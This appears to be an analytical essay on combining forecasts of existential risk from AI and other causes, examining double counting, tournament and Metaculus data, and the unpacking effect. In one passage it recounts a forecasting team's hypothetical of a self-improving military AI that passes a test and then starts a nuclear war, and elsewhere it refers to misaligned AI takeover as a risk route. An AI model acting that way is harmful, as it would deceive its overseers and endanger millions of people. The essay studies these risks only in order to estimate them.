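Suppose the four probabilities are 80%, 30%, 40% and 25%. The misaligned path then has a probability of 9.6% and the other path 3.6%, for a total of 13.2%. The two can be added without double counting because the factor (1 − p₃) restricts the second path to aligned systems. Without that factor, the second path would have a probability of 6% and the total would be 15.6%. The total covers only takeover. In the model, there is no existential risk from AI without a takeover, so the total excludes the risk from a pathogen that terrorists design with an obedient system.

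*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides the total according to whether a civilisation-scale catastrophe happens. If such a catastrophe has a 20% chance, and humanity then has a 70% chance of avoiding every existential outcome, this branch contributes 6%. The other branch covers existential outcomes without such a catastrophe, such as a gradual and permanent loss of control. If these occur in 5% of the remaining 80% of futures, they contribute 4%, for a total of 10%. (These numbers are invented.)

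The two branches can be added without assuming independence. But they do not correspond to misuse and misalignment, since each of those can contribute to both branches. In the first branch, the catastrophe and the existential outcome both occur, but showing that the catastrophe caused the outcome would take a separate argument.

Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* presents a website, part of an AI Safety Camp 2026 project, where people enter their own probabilities into a tree. Users choose the event and the period, so every branch uses the same definition of catastrophe. At each fork, users estimate how likely each kind of world is and how likely catastrophe is in it. For example, if 80% of worlds have a 20% chance of catastrophe and the rest have a 5% chance, the total is 16% + 1% = 17%.

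The first fork separates worlds where AI makes catastrophe more likely from worlds where it doesn't. The 16% from the first kind includes catastrophes that would have happened anyway, so it is higher than the probability that AI causes one. If the risk in those worlds would have been 5% without AI, AI adds only 12 of the 16 percentage points.

The next fork divides dangers by whether they come from a single dominant AI system or from several. Misuse can fall on either side. A rogue state that gets dangerous weapons from one dominant system belongs under "single", while fear among several states with capable AI belongs under "multiple". A user can add up the branches but won't find a separate figure for misuse.

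A follow-up post, also called *We made a map of the doom debate*, describes the branches as "independent and mutually exclusive". Two mutually exclusive branches can't also be independent unless one of them has zero probability, but adding their probabilities only requires them to be mutually exclusive. The site also has ready-made sets of probabilities for prominent people, which are useful for trying out the tool. They are not evidence of what those people believe, because an AI system generated them from public statements and the people have not endorsed them.

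Individual forecasts are harder to interpret because whether two probabilities overlap can depend on a few words. One writer gives a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and about an 8% chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment "in other ways". That phrase makes the two exclusive, so the total is about 10.6% if both figures cover the same period. But the writer uses "p(doom)" only for the 2.6%. Anyone who compares it with a p(doom) that includes misuse would greatly underestimate how worried this writer is.

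Another forecaster gives a 15% chance of an engineered pandemic in the next ten years, and explains that most of the 15% consists of scenarios in which misaligned AI hunts down the surviving humans. If those scenarios account for 10 of the 15 points, and the same person put takeover at 20%, adding the two figures would give 35%, but the true total would be 25%. Without the explanation, a reader could mistake the 15% for an estimate of a misuse route and would have no way to know that it overlaps with the takeover estimate.

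Forecasts about people using AI to seize power have a similar problem. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung classify the concentration of power among those who control an aligned system as a misuse catastrophe. A list that gives separate probabilities to "misuse" in this sense and to "AI-assisted coup" would count every such coup twice. Restricting misuse to attacks by terrorists and criminals avoids this.

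Lists of expert estimates can also mix routes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) presents several figures from Wikipedia as estimates of the risk of human extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI. But Dario Amodei's 10% to 25% includes intentional misuse, according to the list. Christiano's figure on the list is 50%, close to the 46% he gives to all ruined futures in his own breakdown. More than half of that 46% involves no takeover, and he gives only 11% to a takeover in which most humans soon die. Adding a separate estimate for misuse to either man's figure would therefore count some futures twice.

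Experts' comments can reveal overlap even when a study's categories look separate. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one participant warns that misaligned agents could carry out sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Such an attack fits both the misalignment and cyberattack routes. Another participant expects many narrow systems with slightly wrong goals to cause economic and social damage, which could count as misalignment or as gradual loss of control.

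Some surveys avoid double counting by asking for the total directly. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk gave a median probability of 25%, and a mean of 34%, for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The question covered any cause, not only AI, and respondents disagreed about what disempowerment means. One respondent would not count a future in which AI systems are in charge but still carry out humanity's considered wishes.

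The same survey distinguished routes only when it asked where the field should put its resources. Attendees favoured more work on people using AI to seize power, with an average score of +0.78 on a scale from −2 to +2, and slightly less on takeover by misaligned AI, at −0.14. These scores can't be used to divide the 25% between the two routes, because an attendee could think misaligned takeover far more likely and still want extra resources to go to the risk that fewer people are working on.

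## Whether separately estimated risks add up to the total

Some forecasters have estimated the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers separately, and have also estimated the total risk from all of them in answer to a separate question. These forecasts cover more than AI, but we can use them to compare the sum of the parts with the stated total, which few lists of AI routes allow.

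For one forecaster with consistent views, any difference has two sources:

Sum of the parts − total = extra counts from overlap − risk from unlisted causes alone

If the parts add up to more than the total, they must overlap, and if they add up to less, the list must leave something out. Both problems can be present even when the sum equals the total. For example, the sum and the total could both be 12% because three percentage points of double counting cancel out three points of omitted risk. No single part can exceed the total, however much the parts overlap.

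Published figures differ from their totals in both directions:

| Forecast | Sum of the parts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Conference survey, 2008: extinction by 2100 | 17.6% | 19% |
| Toby Ord, 2020: existential catastrophe within 100 years | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Superforecasters, 2022: catastrophe by 2100 | 8.0% | 9.05% |
| Superforecasters, 2022: extinction by 2100 | 0.47% | 1% |
| Calculation from Metaculus forecasts: extinction from catastrophes this century | 4.3% | 1.8% |

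All of these are historical forecasts, from people who did not know how quickly AI would advance in the following years.

### The 2022 tournament

The superforecasters' figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons and other risks. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on short-term questions. The two groups discussed their forecasts for four months, but neither changed the other's views much (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

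The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and counted a fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the superforecasters' median answers for 2100:

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered and natural pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% |
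| Other natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| **Sum** | **8.0%** | **0.47%** |
| **Directly asked total** | **9.05%** | **1%** |

The figures for pathogens come from a separate survey held after the tournament. The institute's funders feared that discussing pathogens publicly could spread dangerous information, so participants answered those questions once, without debating them.

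The separately estimated risks add up to 88% of the total for catastrophe but less than half of the total for extinction. This is partly because the figures are medians. As with the 2020 survey of AI safety researchers, the sum of the medians can be lower than the median total even if every forecaster is consistent, and it can also be higher. Suppose one forecaster gives AI and nuclear war 1% each, a second gives AI 1% and nuclear war 0%, and a third gives AI 0% and nuclear war 1%. If the risks don't overlap, the medians add up to 2%, but the median total is 1%.

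Medians would add up exactly if the forecasters, ranked by their estimates, came in the same order on every question, because the same person would always give the median. This was partly true in the tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological risks.

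Averages avoid the problem, as long as the same people answer every question. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts the extinction forecasts of experts and superforecasters into yearly risks, leaving out answers of exactly zero. The averages for AI, nuclear weapons and natural causes add up to 90% of the average total, while the medians add up to only 50% of the median total. Most of the shortfall therefore seems to come from using medians. The remaining 10% of the average total could be biological risk, which this comparison leaves out.

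But a few very high answers strongly affect the averages. The highest forecast for AI was 3.19% a year, equivalent to a 92% chance of extinction by 2100. That one answer accounts for about a sixth of the average for AI.

At earlier dates, the superforecasters' median for total extinction risk exceeds the sum of their medians for separate risks by an even larger factor. The medians for AI, nuclear weapons and natural causes add up to 0.0015% by 2030 and 0.041% by 2050, but the medians for the total are 0.01% and 0.3%, about seven times as high. By 2100, the total is only 2.2 times the sum of the same three risks. Some people may have entered 0.01% to mean "almost impossible", in which case we can learn little from the comparison for 2030.

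AI experts gave a median of 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, and nuclear experts gave 8% for a nuclear one. These add up to the experts' median total of 20%, but this is probably a coincidence. The 12% comes from 30 people, the 8% from 13 others, and the 20% from experts in all fields. The AI and nuclear figures also account for the whole 20%, leaving nothing for pandemics.

### Nuclear war caused by AI

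Forecasters in the tournament estimated how likely AI was to cause each kind of disaster. The nuclear question covered deaths from "one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons", according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*. The institute avoided the term "nuclear war" so that the question would include terrorism. Neither the AI question nor the nuclear question excludes an AI system that launches nuclear missiles, so a forecaster could count that disaster under both.

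Participants considered catastrophes that would count under more than one risk. One team imagined a military computer virus that learns to improve itself and passes a test in which it has to start a nuclear war. It then starts a real one on May Day, using the military parades as cover. Many forecasters also mentioned that an AI system might release a dangerous pathogen, which would count under both AI and engineered pathogens.

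This overlap can hide how much the list leaves out. Suppose a quarter of the nuclear catastrophes in the superforecasters' 4% are also AI catastrophes. The listed risks add up to 8%, but that sum counts the shared catastrophes twice, so the combined probability is about 7%. To reach the total of 9.05%, unlisted dangers then have to contribute at least two percentage points instead of one.

### Shares that add up to 132%

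The *Ragnarök Question Series*, which began in 2018 on the public forecasting website Metaculus, splits the estimate into steps. Forecasters first estimate the chance that at least 10% of humanity dies within a five-year period before 2100. They then estimate the chance that such a catastrophe, if it occurs, will be due to AI, nuclear war or another cause, and the chance that it will kill at least 95% of people.

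At one point, forecasters gave a 24% chance of a catastrophe, a 22% chance that a catastrophe, if one happened, would be due to AI, and a 51% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people. Multiplying the first two gives a 5.3% chance of an AI catastrophe, and multiplying all three gives a 2.7% chance of near-extinction from AI.

Because this method calculates each part from the total, the parts add up to the total only if the shares add up to 100%. In another set of forecasts they did not:

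| Cause | Share of catastrophes |
|---|---|
| AI | 34% |
| Nuclear war | 30% |
| Engineered pathogens and other biotechnology | 27% |
| Other | 21% |
| Natural pandemics | 11% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 6% |
| Nanotechnology | 3% |
| **Sum** | **132%** |

With a total of 24%, these shares would imply parts that add up to nearly 32%.

If forecasters apply a strict attribution rule, counting one event under several causes can explain little of this excess. A related question in the series counts only catastrophes "principally due to the deployment of AI system(s)", and one event should have only one principal cause. But the same future can contain two catastrophes. Assuming no future has more than two, explaining the whole excess this way would require 32% of the futures with a catastrophe to contain two with different principal causes, which seems high.

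A simpler explanation is that different people answered different questions. People who worry about AI may answer the AI question, and people who worry about pandemics may answer the one on biotechnology. By June 2026, 468 forecasters had given AI a share of 25%. If the other six shares were unchanged, the sum would still be 123%.

One reader of an earlier summary noticed that the separate risks added up to about 14%, which seemed to match the total, and asked whether this meant that forecasters saw little chance of catastrophe from an unknown source. A Metaculus employee replied that forecasters' direct estimate of the total was higher than 14%. Another reader pointed out that even an exact match would be weak evidence, since several catastrophes could happen by 2100.

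By September 2023, Metaculus's forecasts were 6.16% for an AI catastrophe, 2.86% for a nuclear one, 1.52% for one from biotechnology and 2.16% for all others together. These add up to 12.7%, while the chance of at least one catastrophe is 12.2% if the risks are independent. For near-extinction, both figures are 3.7%. The summary that reports these forecasts also gives totals of 17% and 1.9%, but those come from older forecasts and no longer match the parts.

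### When one part exceeds the total

One analyst used Metaculus forecasts to estimate the chance of extinction from each of several dangers. For each one, the analyst took the forecast chances of losing 10% and 95% of the population, then applied guesses about how often humanity would die out after losses of each size. The estimates were 2.84% for AI and between 0.01% and 0.70% for each other danger, for a total of 4.26% if the dangers are independent. Applying the same steps to the forecasts for all causes together gave only 1.77%.

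The risk from AI alone is higher than the direct total, so overlap can't explain the gap, and at least one of the inputs must be wrong.

The error is in the forecasts for the worst disasters:

| Share of humanity killed | AI alone | Sum of all causes | Directly asked total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 95% | 2.4% | 28.1% | 27.8% |
| More than 95% | 7.2% | 10.6% | 4.2% |

For losses below 95%, the parts and the total nearly agree. Above 95%, AI alone is far more likely than all causes together.

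The scoring system may have contributed. Metaculus awards points for accuracy, but nobody could collect them after human extinction. One user half-jokingly advised giving extinction the lowest possible probability. Following that advice would lower the answers to a direct question about near-extinction but would not affect a question about which danger would be responsible for a catastrophe. Other users doubted that points awarded in 2100 would influence anyone's forecast.

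### Toby Ord's list

Ord's *The Precipice* puts the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6. The list of parts includes a category for dangers nobody has foreseen:

| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
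| Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 each |
| Natural pandemics, all other natural risks | 1 in 10,000 each |

The separate estimates add up to 19.0%, or about 1 in 5. If the risks are independent, the total is 17.8%, which rounds to 1 in 6. The published total of 1 in 6 is therefore consistent with independence but not with simple addition. It would also be consistent with the positive correlation that Ord expects between most pairs of risks, since rounding could hide a difference of a percentage point or two.

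A larger difficulty is that it's unclear what the 1 in 10 for AI includes. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* lists several things it might include, such as systems that make catastrophic mistakes while trying to obey, systems that faithfully serve a malicious person, and systems that make nuclear war more likely as a side effect. Ord discusses deliberate misuse and a slow slide into an AI-controlled future but doesn't say whether the estimate covers them. The category "other risks from human activity" also includes dystopias, so a dictatorship that AI keeps in power forever could fall under AI, "other", or both.

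Ord later explained part of the method in an online discussion. For nuclear war and supervolcanoes, Ord assumed that a collapse of civilisation was about ten times as likely as direct extinction, but that humanity would have a 90% chance of recovering. A permanent collapse is then about as likely as direct extinction, so including it roughly doubles the estimate.

Ord's estimate for each danger leaves out its effect on the others. If the world comes close to nuclear war, governments may rush to build AI without safeguards, and an AI takeover may follow even if the war never happens. Ord's method counts that future only under AI, which helps to prevent double counting. It also means that removing the threat of nuclear war could lower the total by much more than the 1 in 1,000 that Ord assigns to it.

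Other forecasters also expect effects of this kind. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger describes a later project in which people who were especially worried about AI said that a long war between major powers by 2030 would considerably change their estimate of AI risk. He suggests that they expected a war to speed up investment in AI.

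### The 2008 Oxford survey

People at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks gave a median probability of 19% for human extinction by 2100. Their medians for the separate causes were 5% for AI, 5% for nanotechnology weapons, 4% for all wars, 2% for an engineered pandemic, 1% for nuclear war and a combined 0.58% for three smaller risks.

The sum is 17.6%, but "all wars" presumably includes nuclear war. Counting nuclear war only once lowers the sum to 16.6% and widens the gap between the sum and the total from 1.4 to 2.4 points. Nanotechnology weapons may also be double counted, because deaths from their use in a war would fall under "all wars" too. Yet respondents gave these weapons a higher probability than all wars together, so either they expected some of the attacks to happen outside wars or the medians are inconsistent.

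People who consider extinction likely are more willing to attend a conference about it, so the 19% is not a neutral estimate of the risk. That bias could raise both the estimates for the separate risks and the estimate for the total, so it matters less when comparing the two.

### The unpacking effect

Estimates of separate risks can also add up to more than the estimated total when the risks don't overlap. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler described this as the unpacking effect in 1994. People judge how likely a described event is by the examples that come to mind, and a detailed description brings more examples to mind than a general one. The probabilities they give to the parts of an event therefore tend to add up to more than the probability they give to the whole.

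In one of Tversky and Koehler's studies, students estimated the probability that a random person's death had a particular cause. One group's average estimate for natural causes was 58%. Another group estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and its average estimates added up to 73%. Official statistics assign each death to one cause, so double counting can't explain the extra 15 points.

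Asking about AI risks separately could produce a higher total than asking about them together. Someone asked only about "an AI catastrophe" may think of a hostile superintelligence and answer 10%. Asked next about takeover, misuse and war, the same person may answer 6%, 5% and 4%, which add up to 15%. The extra 5 points could come from counting some scenarios under more than one route, from thinking of routes the first question didn't bring to mind, or from both.

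Asking how often the catastrophes would occur together can separate overlap from inconsistency. Suppose this person thinks that exactly two of them would occur in only 1% of futures, and that all three never would. The three routes then have a combined probability of 14%, which is still above the person's original estimate of 10%. Overlap explains one point of the 5-point gap, and the other four come from inconsistent answers. Subtracting all 5 points as overlap would hide the inconsistency, and would give the right total only if the original 10% was the better judgment.

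It often isn't clear which figure is better. The detailed questions may have reminded the person of real dangers they overlooked when answering the general question, but they may also have made unlikely stories seem vivid. The effect resembles the earlier finding that people who see a fault tree with missing branches assign too little probability to "all other".

The Metaculus shares fit this pattern, though differences between the groups of forecasters could also produce it. The tournament medians show the opposite pattern. Tournament participants considered the separate risks as well as the total, so they were already thinking about the dangers, which may have weakened the effect.

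### Are the estimates too unreliable to correct?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and astronomers can calculate the paths of asteroids, but nobody has comparable records or theories for AI catastrophe. Forecasters can still give personal judgments, but a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that they can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk. If the estimates are this unreliable, correcting their sum for overlap may seem pointless.

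The tournament supports much of this objection. Karger says in the interview that researchers "don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". In a parallel survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than in percentages. An institute employee thought that the tournament's participants were less sensitive to the format, because experts had already formed views and superforecasters were used to probabilities. Even a much smaller effect from the format could be larger than any correction for overlap.

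The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions that have since been settled. Superforecasters had put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts had put it at 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so we can't use these results to decide whose estimates of extinction to trust.

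Yann LeCun, who founded the AI company AMI Labs, calls any estimate of p(doom) a wild guess, according to Axios, but he adds that doom from AI is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". If a nuclear war started by AI counts as doom, then he must think that most nuclear holocausts would have some other cause.

Checking whether estimates are consistent doesn't require knowing what will happen. An AI risk of 2.84% and a total risk of 1.77% can't both be right, whether or not humanity survives the century.

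The same kind of check works across studies. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 41 superforecasters how likely it was that nuclear incidents would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 1%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity at 0.5% by 2030 and 1.83% by 2050. If the risk grows evenly between those dates, it reaches about 1.5% by 2045.

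Any war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so the less deadly event should have the higher probability, but its probability is lower. This mismatch means that a reader can't use the two medians in one calculation. It doesn't prove that any individual was inconsistent, because the two groups did not contain exactly the same people, and some may have changed their minds in two years. The nuclear experts' medians don't have this problem, at 5% for the smaller disaster by 2045 and 3.4% for the larger one by 2050.

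Passing such a check doesn't make an estimate accurate. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 0.001% and the total risk at 0.002% is as consistent as someone who puts them at 40% and 60%. So Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to using the totals in policy still applies after a forecaster has removed every overlap. It applies less to the correction for overlap, because the ratio between the sum and the total stays the same even if all the estimates are ten times too high.

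The ratio is meaningful only if the errors affect the parts and the total in a similar way. A forecaster can make this more likely by asking the same people about both, in the same format and with the same threshold for catastrophe. When the list is long, rounding up small percentages can inflate the sum. If people enter 1% for anything they consider very unlikely, twenty risks of 0.01% each will add up to 20% instead of 0.2%, even if none overlap.
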